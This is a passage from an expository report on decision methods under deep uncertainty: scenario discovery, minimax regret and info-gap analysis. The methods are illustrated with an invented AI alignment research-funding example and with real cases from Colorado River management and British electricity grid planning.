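The box with limits of 0.5 would make a good stopping rule. If the funder finds strong evidence that both unknowns are above 0.5, the portfolio is almost certainly doing harm, and the funder should stop or move the money. But the portfolio can still do harm outside this box, which misses 39 percent of the failures. With *u* at 0.9 and *w* at 0.3, for instance, the portfolio raises the risk by 0.7 even though the tests are fairly good.

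The box with limits of 0.3 works better as a checklist before funding. More than a quarter of the futures inside it are harmless, so a funder who stopped whenever both unknowns exceeded 0.3 would often give up a useful portfolio. But a funder who can show that one of the unknowns is below 0.3 has ruled out most of the danger. If *u* is below 0.3, the portfolio fails in only 2 percent of the remaining futures, compared with 12 percent if *w* is below 0.3. In this example, a study of spillover would be more reassuring than an equally good study of the tests.

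The funder can also use either box to redesign the portfolio. Moving half the budget to theory and splitting the rest between training methods and tests changes the result to 3 − 2.5*u* − 2*w*. The new portfolio fails in 22.5 percent of futures instead of 40, and its worst result improves from −4 to −1.5, but its best result drops from 5 to 3. The funder could instead pay for work that makes tests harder to recognize, which would lower *w*, and then run the search again.

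### The Colorado River Basin Study

The best-known use of scenario discovery concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement and a 1944 treaty entitle users to 16.5 million acre-feet of water a year. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep, about 326,000 gallons.) From 2016 to 2025, the river's natural flow, meaning what it would carry without dams and diversions, averaged only 12.1 million acre-feet a year.

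In 2010 the seven Colorado River states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's big dams, began a study of supply and demand up to 2060. RAND first tried Robust Decision Making on the problem, and the bureau then adopted it for the full study, which came out in 2012. The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions, which gave 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from past records, tree rings and climate models. A simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs then calculated what would happen in each future, month by month.

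The study had a separate standard for each half of the basin. In the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), Lake Mead had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet. In the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming), the flow downstream had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten-year period.

Under the existing rules, the Lower Basin was vulnerable when two things happened together:

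- the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year
- at least one eight-year drought had an average flow below 13 million.

The study named this scenario Low Historical Supply because such conditions had already occurred, which made it hard to dismiss as a product of pessimistic climate models. In the climate projections, it occurred when the region was at least 2°F warmer and precipitation was less than 105 percent of the historical average, so even slightly more rain and snow than in the past might not prevent it. The Upper Basin's main vulnerability, Declining Supply, appeared only in projections of the future.

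The study then tested four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third included every measure in either one, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. In the simulation, managers added measures only when reservoir levels and recent flows fell past set points. In the Declining Supply futures, the reliability portfolio and the all-inclusive one did the most to keep Lake Mead from falling critically low, but they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio did less to protect the lake and cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

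Managers went ahead with developing the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures, but did not commit to a full portfolio. In 2015 Evan Bloom of RAND extended the analysis and found that if there was about a 30 percent chance of severely declining supply, all the measures in the study would probably fall short. The basin would then need bigger changes, such as new water markets, higher prices or new technology.

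The drought continued, and from 2012 to 2021 the river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, well below the 13 million in the study's drought condition. The study had described the danger correctly, but that did not guarantee a large enough response. The agency later concluded that its 2007 operating rules had not been robust enough to stop the reservoirs from falling.

### New operating rules for the river

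Those rules expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used scenario discovery again to help write their replacements. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes this as the basin's first decision process to apply methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) to many resources at once. The work covered 17 subjects, including fish, electricity and air quality, in more than 100 analyses. The bureau also built a website where anyone could design and test operating rules. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 sets of rules, and their work helped shape one of the official options.

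The January 2026 draft combined 400 flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures. The bureau used an unusually simple form of PRIM. It tried 15 measures of river flow one at a time, such as the driest single year or the driest ten-year period, and for each it looked for a cutoff that separated success from failure, set so that about 90 percent of the futures on the "safe" side were successes. It then picked the measure that best predicted failures. In the invented example, the box with limits of 0.3 would pass the 90 percent test because 92 percent of the futures outside it do no harm, while the box with limits of 0.5 would fail because that share is 79 percent.

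The final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), compares the options. For each option, the table shows the largest cut in deliveries it plans for and the ten-year average flow at or below which each reservoir would probably fall too low at least once. Too low means below 3,500 feet for Lake Powell, which is just above the level where Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity, and below 975 feet for Lake Mead. Flows and cuts are in millions of acre-feet a year.

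| Option | Largest planned cut | Flow at which Powell fails | Flow at which Mead fails | Futures in which Powell never fails, 2027–2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 4% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 19% |
| Supply Driven (cuts by legal priority) | 2.1 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 35% |
| Preferred option, as modeled | 3.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 58% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 81% |
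| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 94% |

The flow cutoffs are more useful than the percentages because people can compare them with the river's history. The driest ten years on record averaged 11.8 million acre-feet, and under Basic Coordination even a slightly wetter decade would put Lake Powell in trouble. The two measures can also give different rankings. Supply Driven looks worse than Basic Coordination by its flow cutoff but better by its share of futures, perhaps partly because the cutoffs cover only the ten years to 2036.

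The bureau's preferred option allows higher releases from Glen Canyon Dam and, on average, smaller cuts than the other highly protective options, but it protects Lake Powell less in extreme drought. In futures where the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet, the lake stays above 3,500 feet in 62 percent of months under the preferred option, compared with 87 percent under Maximum Operational Flexibility. Scenario discovery could show this trade-off, but the choice still depended on how much the bureau valued deliveries, electricity and stored water.

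Conservation groups welcomed the approach. In comments that Audubon (2026) published, a coalition called the draft "an important step forward" because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover. But the states never agreed on long-term rules, and on August 21, 2026, the government adopted the preferred option without their consensus, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The decision sets a framework for 2027 to 2036, and the government expects to issue new operating rules every two years during that period. Both reservoirs had reached record lows in the weeks before the decision, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

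The rules for 2027 and 2028 require Arizona, California and Nevada to use a combined 1.25 million acre-feet less water each year (Wallace, 2026, *New Colorado River rules require Lower Basin cutbacks*). Nevada sued, and in October Arizona's water department asked to join the case (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). The Central Arizona Project, which supplies the state's most populated regions, did the same later that month. It argues that the plan disregards the 1922 agreement, but it is still negotiating with California and Nevada over water use through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). By November 6, the federal government had asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

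The analysis showed at what flows each option would fail, but it could not settle who should give up water.

### When the box is the wrong shape

PRIM draws boxes that limit each unknown separately, but many real failures depend on the sum of several unknowns. In the invented example, a large *u* can make up for a small *w*, so the edge of the harmful region is a diagonal line. Any single box must either include harmless futures near that line or leave out harmful ones.

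One remedy is to use several boxes. The box with limits of 0.5 has 61 percent coverage. Adding a second box, where *u* is above 0.8 and *w* is between 0.25 and 0.5, raises coverage to 73 percent and adds no false alarms, because every future in the second box is harmful. But the funder then has two sets of conditions to remember, and a third or fourth box would soon make the description as hard to use as the original list.

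Another remedy, proposed by Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues in 2013, is to rotate the axes before searching, so that the algorithm looks for limits on combinations of unknowns. In the example, the single condition that 5*u* + 4*w* exceeds 5 has perfect density and perfect coverage. However, a weighted sum is harder to picture, and a funder can't monitor it without measuring both parts. Some combinations have an obvious meaning, though. A ten-year average flow combines ten separate years, which is one reason the Bureau of Reclamation could describe failure well with a single number. An alignment funder might look for a similar total, such as the number of months by which the whole portfolio brings powerful AI forward.

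A box can also include a condition only by chance, especially when a model has many unknowns and the analyst runs few futures. In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Lempert suggested two checks. The analyst can repeat the search on random parts of the data to see whether the same limits appear, and can estimate the probability that each limit would appear by chance. These checks catch accidents of sampling but don't test whether the model itself is right.

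### When the ranges decide the answer

How often the equal split fails depends on the assumed ranges, as it did for training methods alone. If everyone agreed that *w* could not exceed 0.5, the split would fail in 20 percent of futures instead of 40 percent.

Assuming that the unknowns are independent can matter even more. If *u* and *w* were always equal, the portfolio would fail in 44 percent of futures. If they always added up to 1, it would never do harm. The diagonal line stays in the same place in all these cases, and only the mix of futures on either side changes. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* illustrates the problem using the example of hundreds of water users in the Colorado basin. Assumptions about ranges and independence can affect which unknowns seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

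An analyst can deal with this by repeating the search with wider and narrower ranges and with different assumptions about how the unknowns are related. A condition that appears in every search deserves more trust than one that depends on a particular choice. Reporting break-even points also helps.

The box also depends on how failure is defined. *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests* (2020) examines the vulnerabilities of hundreds of users in Colorado, whose water rights determine how the risks are distributed among them. A plan that works for the whole basin can still leave particular users short of water. Similarly, an alignment funder who bases the box on the total risk of catastrophe could miss futures in which a project does great damage at one company while others become slightly safer.

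The failure conditions found also depend on which portfolio is studied. In the invented example, a portfolio of tests alone fails when *w* is above 0.5, whatever the value of *u*. A funder who studied only that portfolio would see the risk of misleading tests and might switch entirely to training methods, which fail when *u* is above 0.6. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) warn in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* that planners who design new options around one plan's failures can miss better ones.

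To remedy this, they keep only the futures in which every measure of success falls in the worse half of its range, then pick a small set of these that differ from one another as much as possible. They search for good plans in each. On a standard test problem about a town that pollutes a lake, this produced more robust plans and a wider choice of trade-offs than designing for a single reference future. The lake problem is hypothetical, so the result shows that the technique can work but not how much it would help a real planner.

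### When a share of futures looks like a probability

The equal split fails in 40 percent of futures, but as with the Inland Empire water plan, that does not mean a 40 percent chance of harm. The Bureau of Reclamation makes the same point about its own figures in the January draft. The Bureau included flows far outside the historical record to find where plans fail, and used the resulting percentages to rank the options.

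Even so, the bureau's final study slips into the language of probability in places. A note beside the percentages for Lake Powell says that the higher the figure, "the more likely Lake Powell will remain above the minimum power pool". The study also calls its preferred option "reasonably unlikely" to fail within ten years because the river has never been dry enough for long enough. Yet the same paragraph warns that 2017 to 2026 will probably be the driest ten years on record, at about 11.5 million acre-feet a year. The river has repeatedly broken records since 2000, which was the bureau's reason for not relying on probabilities. Specialists who had explained the distinction carefully still lost sight of it, so a busy grantmaker reading a one-page summary easily could too.

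Planners can bring in probabilities at the end, as Bloom did for the Colorado, by asking how likely the dangerous scenario would have to be to change the choice of plan. In the invented example, if futures are equally likely within each region, the equal split averages −1.75 inside the box whose limits are 0.5, and 1.25 outside that box. Theory is worth 1 everywhere, so the split has the better average only if the chance of being in the box is below about 8 percent. Anyone who thinks that chance could easily be 20 percent should prefer theory.

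## Regret analysis: comparing each portfolio with the best available one

Scenario discovery finds the conditions in which a portfolio fails, but it doesn't show how much better another portfolio would have done there. A portfolio that lowers the risk by 1 unit has done as well as possible if no other would have lowered it more, but if another would have lowered it by 6, the funder missed a further reduction of 5 units.

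Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available in the same future. If *V*(*p*, *f*) is the result of portfolio *p* in future *f*, then

regret(*p*, *f*) = max over *q* of *V*(*q*, *f*) − *V*(*p*, *f*)

where *q* runs over every portfolio the funder could have chosen. The best portfolio in a future has a regret of 0, and all the others have a regret of 0 or more.

Economists usually credit the minimax regret rule to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who described it in 1951. The planner finds each portfolio's largest regret in any future, then chooses the portfolio for which this figure is smallest:

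choose *p* to minimize max over *f* of regret(*p*, *f*)

The rule needs no probabilities. Gan used it to find the best fixed division of a company's computing power.

### The regret table

In the invented example, the best available results in the four corner futures are 6, 4, 6 and 1. A choice's regret in each future is the best available result minus the choice's own result.

| Choice (invented example) | *u* = 0, *w* = 0 | *u* = 1, *w* = 0 | *u* = 0, *w* = 1 | *u* = 1, *w* = 1 | Largest regret |
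|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Training methods | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Tests | 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Spend nothing | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 80% theory, 20% training methods | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Theory has the lowest maximum regret of the three lines of work, but a mix of theory and training methods can lower it further. If a share *b* of the budget goes to training methods and the rest to theory, the regret is 5 − 5*b* when *u* is 0, and 3 + 5*b* when *u* is 1 and *w* is 0. Raising *b* lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal. This happens at *b* = 0.2, where both are 4.

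No other mix has a largest regret below 4. In the two futures where exactly one unknown turns out badly, the best available results are 4 and 6, which average 5. Across those futures, theory and training methods each average 1 and tests average 0, so no mix can average more than 1. Every mix therefore has an average regret of at least 4 across the two, so its largest regret must also be at least 4.

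The 80/20 mix lowers the risk by 2 when *u* is 0 and leaves it unchanged when *u* is 1, so it never raises the risk. A funder who wanted the best worst-case result would fund only theory, which always lowers the risk by 1. The regret rule is less cautious because it also counts the benefits given up by funding only theory.

However, the recommended mix avoids harm only by luck. If training methods were worth 8 at best instead of 6, the rule would give them a third of the budget, and the mix would raise the risk by about 0.7 when *u* is 1. Regret counts a missed benefit of 5 the same as a harm of 5. An equal split between training methods and tests has a largest regret of 5, the same as theory, although the split raises the risk in 40 percent of futures and theory never does.

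A funder who refuses to do harm therefore has to add that condition separately, by discarding portfolios that could raise the risk and comparing regrets among the rest. The choice can depend on whether the discarded portfolios still count as "available" when the funder works out the best result in each future.

### How an unwanted project can change the choice

Suppose someone proposes a reckless project with results of 10, −10, 6 and −10 in the four corner futures. Almost nobody would choose it, and its own largest regret is 14. But it raises the best available result in the first future from 6 to 10, which adds 4 to every other choice's regret there. Theory's largest regret rises from 5 to 9, while that of training methods stays at 8, so training methods now rank above theory even though the results of both are unchanged.

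Adding the reckless project to the list affects mixes even more. The mix that minimizes the largest regret is then 60 percent training methods, 37.5 percent tests and 2.5 percent theory. It spends nothing on the reckless project, but it raises the risk by about 3.9 if both unknowns turn out badly, whereas the 80/20 mix never raises it.

Stan Zachary calls this property "dubious" and somewhat illogical in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016). Choosing the portfolio with the best worst-case result avoids this flaw, as does choosing the one with the best average result.

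Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) answered the criticism in its *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, where it argued that an added option can change the choice only if it would be the best one in at least one scenario. Such an option isn't irrelevant, because planners could regret not having chosen it. NESO's remedy was to include only options that someone could deliver.

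An engineer can usually say whether a company could build a power line, but a grantmaker can't easily rule out a long-shot research project that promises spectacular results. Someone who wanted the funder to support training methods could even add such a project to the list to influence the result. It would help to settle the list before calculating any regrets, and to repeat the calculation leaving out each doubtful project in turn.

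### The case for using probabilities

A funder who maximizes expected value weights each future by its probability and chooses the portfolio with the best average result. In the example, training methods average 6 minus 10 times the expected value of *u*, so they beat theory if that expected value is below 0.5. Tests beat theory if the expected value of *w* is below 0.375. Because the model adds up its parts, only these expected values matter, and the best choice is to put the whole budget into the line with the highest average.

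Minimizing average regret leads to the same choice as maximizing the average result, as Zachary notes, because the average of the best available results is the same whatever the funder does. Minimax regret can lead to a different choice because it uses the maximum regret instead of the average.

Averages make particular sense when the result is a change in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose *u* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Training methods then have a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 6 percentage points and a 50 percent chance of raising it by 4. On average they lower it by 1 point, the same as theory, so someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no reason to prefer theory. People often have good reason to avoid gambling with their savings, because losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps, but every percentage point of catastrophe risk is equally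 bad.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't make a choice neutral. The 80/20 mix has the best average only if the expected value of *u* is exactly 0.5. A funder who thinks it is 0.2 expects training methods to lower the risk by 4 and the mix to lower it by only 1.6. That funder would need a good reason to choose the mix and give up the further reduction of 2.4.

The probabilities don't have to be exact. If every adviser puts the expected value of *u* between 0.1 and 0.4, training methods beat theory for all of them. If their estimates run from 0.3 to 0.7, the choice depends on whose estimate is right, and they need to discuss that.

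The main objection is that the probabilities come from people with biases and interests. NESO pointed out that a gas company would probably think a low-carbon future less likely than a wind-farm developer would, even if both answered honestly. It also worried that someone could change a recommendation by adjusting a single probability, and that the abuse would be hard to prove. Alignment funders have the same problem with applicants' estimates of spillover.

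But whoever chooses the most extreme futures has similar power over the regret rule, and their influence is harder to see. This is a reason to state probabilities as ranges and show which probabilities would change the decision. This approach doesn't help a funder whose advisers can't agree even on a range.

### How Britain used the rule to plan its grid

British energy planners widely used the minimax regret rule, which they call "least worst regret". Kvekvetsia (2024) lists network planning, auctions for generating capacity and the purchase of emergency reserves among its uses.

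The transmission network's planners had to recommend each year which upgrades to pursue. When the lines out of a region can't carry all the power available there, the system operator pays some generators to produce less and others elsewhere to produce more. Upgrading the network reduces these payments, but upgrading too early, or where it turns out not to be needed, wastes money.

NESO published a detailed description of the method in July 2020. For each of several scenarios of future supply and demand, planners simulated 20 years of the system's operation, at eight points in each day. They added upgrades one at a time until another would cost more than it saved, and worked out the best completion year for each. They called an upgrade "critical" if delaying it by a year would make it miss that date in at least one scenario. For each region, they then listed every possible combination of decisions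 to proceed with or delay each critical upgrade, so two upgrades gave four combinations and ten would give 1,024.

The planners calculated the regret of each combination in each scenario and recommended the combination with the smallest maximum regret. The recommendation covered only the coming year's spending. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that after a year they would know which scenario was coming true.

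NESO illustrated the method with two hypothetical upgrades. In scenario A, both are needed as early as possible. In scenario B, the second can wait three years. In scenario C, the first can wait seven years and the second is never needed. The table gives the net benefit of each choice in millions of pounds.

| Choice for the coming year | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
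| Proceed with both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 15 |
| Proceed with the first only | 149 | 100 | 145 | 51 |
| Proceed with the second only | 98 | 65 | 140 | 102 |
| Delay both | 47 | 68 | 150 | 153 |

Proceeding with both has the smallest maximum regret, £15 million, which occurs in scenario C. Delaying both is best in C but gives up £153 million in A. Minimising the maximum regret therefore means accepting a small waste in C to avoid a large loss in A. Assigning the scenarios equal probabilities would lead to the same choice here.

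### Two scenarios that decide the result

Zachary proved that only two scenarios determine the result of a least worst regret analysis when planners are choosing an amount of something, such as generating capacity, and each scenario's costs form a smooth, bowl-shaped curve around its best amount. One scenario's best amount is higher than the amount selected and the other's is lower, and the selected amount makes their regrets equal. The remaining scenarios could change considerably without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

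He tested this on a real decision from 2015, when National Grid, which then ran the system, had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Its report considered 19 scenarios and variants. Two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. National Grid recommended 47.9 because it had to pick an amount that matched one of its scenarios.

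The sensitivity had little effect in this case. Giving all 19 cases equal probability would have led to 48.0 gigawatts, and using only the five main scenarios to 47.7. Zachary explains that this is because the cases were fairly evenly spaced and their regret curves had nearly the same shape.

An alignment funder can't count on such agreement. In the invented example, doubling the largest possible harm from training methods, from 10 to 20, cuts the share of training methods in the recommended mix from 20 to 10 percent. The mix changes even if nobody thinks such a large harm is likely. The future in which both unknowns turn out badly has almost no influence on the mix, because even the best choice there achieves only 1, which leaves little to regret.

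In September 2016 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked for a further review of the network method because it feared that a single scenario with rapid growth in green energy could trigger unnecessary upgrades. According to NESO's review, this fear was justified. The regret from an unneeded line can't exceed the line's cost, but the regret from a missing line has no upper limit, since the cost of managing congestion probably rises faster and faster as congestion worsens.

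The review also found that the method could favour going ahead early in a project and delaying it near the end. Early design work costs little, so one scenario in which the line is badly needed is enough to justify it. Construction can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in a year, so one scenario in which the line isn't needed can be enough to delay it. A research funder using the same method might pay for many pilot studies and then refuse to expand the successful ones.

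### What the planners changed

NESO kept the rule as the most practical choice. It also kept the green scenario, the only one that met the country's 2050 carbon target. It defended the rule partly by citing experiments in which people tried to avoid regret. Those experiments explain why the rule appeals to people, but not why a public body should follow it.

The review introduced two safeguards. One was to calculate how likely the scenario behind a recommendation would have to be for the same choice to have the best average result. In the example above, proceeding with both upgrades beats proceeding with the first only if

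200*p* + 135(1 − *p*) > 149*p* + 145(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of scenario A and 1 − *p* that of scenario C. The solution is a *p* above about 16 percent. If planners thought A much less likely than that, they had reason to question the recommendation.

The other safeguard was a committee of senior managers that reviewed close decisions, with Ofgem allowed to observe. Its members were supposed to consider how likely future events were and to avoid being too cautious or too bold. Planners had adopted the regret rule to avoid judging probabilities, but the safeguards required those judgments again wherever the choice was close. To help the committee with these decisions, NESO also adopted a version of the rule for 2021/22 that gives scenarios different weights, which it developed with the University of Melbourne.

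In *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), a team of consultants and academics that included Zachary, recommended replacing the rule with robust Bayesian analysis. This method calculates the average cost of each option under many different sets of probabilities and looks for an option that is best, or nearly best, under all plausible ones.

The team compared the two methods on the 32 possible combinations of five upgrades, in four scenarios. Building all five was the best option under both methods. It had the lowest average cost in 99.4 percent of the sets of probabilities the team tried. When the team added £10 million, or 0.04 percent, to the cost of building all five in one scenario, the regret rule selected a combination that left out one upgrade.

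This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. The Bayesian analysis also switched its first choice, and the two combinations cost nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one would have mattered little. The Bayesian analysis had the advantage of showing how close the decision was. The new first choice was best in only 57 percent of the sets of probabilities, rising to 84 percent if planners believed one particular scenario was at least 40 percent likely. These percentages depend on which sets the team tried, so they aren't the chance that a choice is right.

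### What the operator uses now

NESO still uses least worst regret for some decisions. Its *tCSNP2 Refresh methodology*, which covers an interim transmission plan, keeps the single-year version, and Ofgem (2026) approved the methodology in April. NESO also uses least worst regret to recommend how much generating capacity to buy. Since 2025 it has added a risk premium to the result, because the analysis now relies more on simulations of random events and includes fewer scenarios. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews the work, supports the premium as an ad hoc correction.

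For the long-term network plan, by contrast, NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) has planners design the network for one chosen pathway of future supply and demand. They filter possible designs by net benefit, rank them by environmental and community effects and by how easily companies could build and operate them, and then compare the costs and benefits of the best few. They test the preferred design against changes such as higher costs or different weather only after this comparison. The steps for choosing a design include neither a regret calculation nor the Bayesian analysis that Palmer and colleagues recommended. Ofgem approved the method on April 15, subject to conditions, in its *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026).

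Planning for one pathway makes more sense for a national grid than for alignment research. The government can endorse the plan behind the pathway and use policy to help bring it about. A research funder has no comparable influence over when powerful AI arrives or whether safety tests give misleading results.

### Softer versions of the rule

Analysts at RAND often look for plans with low regret in most futures instead of minimizing the largest regret. One way is to compare portfolios by a high percentile of regret, such as the 90th, which a portfolio's regret exceeds in only a tenth of the futures. A few extreme futures then can't determine the result by themselves.

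The table applies this to the invented example, with futures spread evenly over the ranges of *u* and *w*.

| Portfolio (invented example) | Largest regret | 90th-percentile regret | Share of futures in which risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Training methods | 8 | 4.6 | 40% |
| Tests | 10 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 80% theory, 20% training methods | 4 | 3.3 | 0% |
| 50% theory, 50% training methods | 5.5 | 2.7 | 30% |

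Training methods are almost as good as theory when judged by the percentile, because their largest regrets occur only in a small part of the range. The even split between the two now beats the 80/20 mix, although it raises the risk in 30 percent of futures.

A portfolio's 90th-percentile regret depends on which futures the analyst includes, and it ignores the tenth of futures with the most regret. An electricity company that can recover from an expensive mistake may reasonably ignore those futures, but for alignment research they could include the ones in which the research does the most damage.

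A funder could first set a limit on harm, then use the percentile only to choose among the portfolios that meet it. If the limit is no increase in risk in any future, the even split does not meet it, and the 80/20 mix has lower regret than theory on both measures.

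## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the estimates can be before a portfolio does harm

In info-gap analysis, the planner starts from one best estimate, sets a requirement, and works out how wrong the estimate can be before a portfolio stops meeting the requirement. The planner doesn't have to set limits on the unknowns in advance. Scenario discovery and regret analysis both start from a range for each unknown, and changing the range can change the answer.

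Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, developed the method from earlier work on mechanical reliability, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. An "info-gap" is the difference between what a planner knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

### Widening the range until something fails

The planner needs a model that gives a portfolio's result in any future, a requirement, and a description of how far the estimates might be off. This description is a family of ranges. Let *U*(*h*) be the set of all futures within an error of *h* from the best estimate. *U*(0) contains only the estimate itself, and each wider range contains all the narrower ones. As before, *V*(*p*, *f*) is the result of portfolio *p* in future *f*. If *r* is the lowest acceptable result, then

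robustness(*p*, *r*) = the largest *h* for which *V*(*p*, *f*) ≥ *r* for every *f* in *U*(*h*)

The planner widens the range a little at a time, finds the worst result inside it, and stops when that result falls below *r*. The calculation uses no probabilities. A portfolio that misses the requirement even when the estimate is exactly right has a robustness of zero.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, recommends deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that still achieves it under the largest error in the models. This rule is called robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. Ben-Haim contrasts it with choosing the option the models predict will turn out best. The models may be badly wrong, and the option with the best prediction is often not the one that can tolerate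 the most error. The required result can be very demanding, and people who say they are maximizing often only need to meet a requirement. For example, a stockbroker may advertise the ability to maximize clients' wealth but only has to do better than other brokers over the year.

### The example from a best estimate

Suppose the funder in the invented example has a best estimate of 0.2 for both *u*, the harm from faster capabilities, and *w*, how far the tests mislead. If both estimates are right, training methods lower the risk by 4, tests by 2.4, the 80/20 mix of theory and training methods by 1.6, and theory by 1. If either estimate could be off by *h*, the worst value of each unknown is 0.2 + *h*, and the worst results are:

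- theory: 1
- training methods: 4 − 10*h*
- tests: 2.4 − 8*h*
- the 80/20 mix: 1.6 − 2*h*

The table gives the robustness of each choice for four requirements.

| Choice (invented example) | Lower the risk by at least 2 | Lower it by at least 1.2 | Lower it by at least 0.5 | Do not raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Fails at once | Fails at once | Never fails | Never fails |
| Training methods | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
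| Tests | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| 80/20 mix | Fails at once | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.8 |

If the funder requires that a portfolio not raise the risk, training methods tolerate an error of 0.4 and tests an error of 0.3. The mix tolerates an error of 0.8, which takes *u* to 1, the top of its assumed range, so the mix never raises the risk within that range. If the funder later learned that *u* could be as high as 2, the mix could raise the risk, but training methods would still tolerate an error of 0.4.

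When *h* is 0.3, theory, training methods and the mix all have the same worst result, a reduction in risk of 1. Training methods have the best worst result when the error is smaller, and theory does when it is larger. A funder who needs to lower the risk by more than 1 should therefore choose training methods, and one who would accept a smaller reduction should choose theory. The mix is never more robust than both, although it is as robust as theory when the funder only needs to avoid raising the risk.

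Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal. It is typical of an innovation dilemma, his term for a choice in which a new option is expected to do better than the familiar one but is much less certain. The planner should change if the familiar option clearly isn't good enough and keep it if it is fine. In alignment, two funders who agree on every estimate can still disagree about the portfolio. A funder who believes that current research falls far short of preventing a catastrophe has a reason to set a high requirement and gamble on training methods, while one who mainly wants to avoid making things worse has a reason to prefer theory.

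A higher requirement always leaves less room for error, which Ben-Haim and Cogan call the trade-off in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*. They call a second property zeroing: a planner who demands exactly the predicted result has no room for error. For example, training methods lower the risk by the predicted 4 only if *u* is no higher than the estimate. A grant application that reports only its predicted benefit therefore describes a result with zero robustness. Neither property applies to theory here because the example treats its value as known for certain, which is not true of any real project.

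When two choices are equally robust, Ben-Haim suggests comparing their "opportuneness", the smallest error at which a better-than-expected result becomes possible. Suppose the funder would be delighted to lower the risk by 2 without ever raising it. The mix can do this if *u* turns out to be 0 instead of 0.2, an error of 0.2 in the funder's favor. Theory can never do it, so the mix is the better choice by this measure.

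### How the choice of scale affects the ranking

Using one *h* for both unknowns assumes that an error of 0.1 in *u* is as easy to make as an error of 0.1 in *w*. If the funder trusts the estimate of *w* more and lets it move only half as far, the tests' tolerance doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and they rank above training methods, although neither project has changed. The funder has to defend the relative scale of the errors as carefully as the estimates themselves.

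The robustness figure also reflects little of the benefit of spreading the money, because it assumes that every unknown moves in the harmful direction at once. An equal split between training methods and tests has a worst result of 3.2 − 9*h* and tolerates an error of about 0.36, which is between the figures for its two parts. Such a split is attractive partly because *u* may turn out badly while *w* does not, and the robustness figure doesn't account for this.

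### A reservoir in Cornwall

*Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty* (Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan, 2012) compares 81 ways of managing the water supply around Penzance, in southwest England, where the 1,200-megaliter Drift reservoir meets about 89 percent of demand. English water companies usually deal with uncertainty by adding a safety margin to forecast demand. They give each unknown a probability distribution, combine the distributions, and choose one percentile of the result as the margin. Korteling and colleagues objected that nobody knows the right distributions, least of all for the extreme droughts that matter most.

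The options included expanding the reservoir, using water more efficiently, collecting rainwater and reusing lightly soiled household water. The team simulated each one day by day over 25 years in a simplified model of the system, using river flows from 1962 to 1986 adjusted for climate change. The first run used central estimates of nine unknowns, such as growth in demand and the number of homes that would adopt water-saving measures. To measure robustness, the team moved the unknowns a step further in the harmful direction with each later run. It pushed four of them beyond the range that the usual method covers, until the reservoir ran dry. It calculated the risk of shortage as the probability that the water would fall below a drought line, multiplied by the average shortfall.

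The team found a preference reversal beyond the usual range, where some options that had done worse near the central estimates did better than their rivals. Expanding the reservoir was best for water supply alone. But efficiency measures and rainwater collection did as well as or better than some of the supply projects when at least half the population adopted them.

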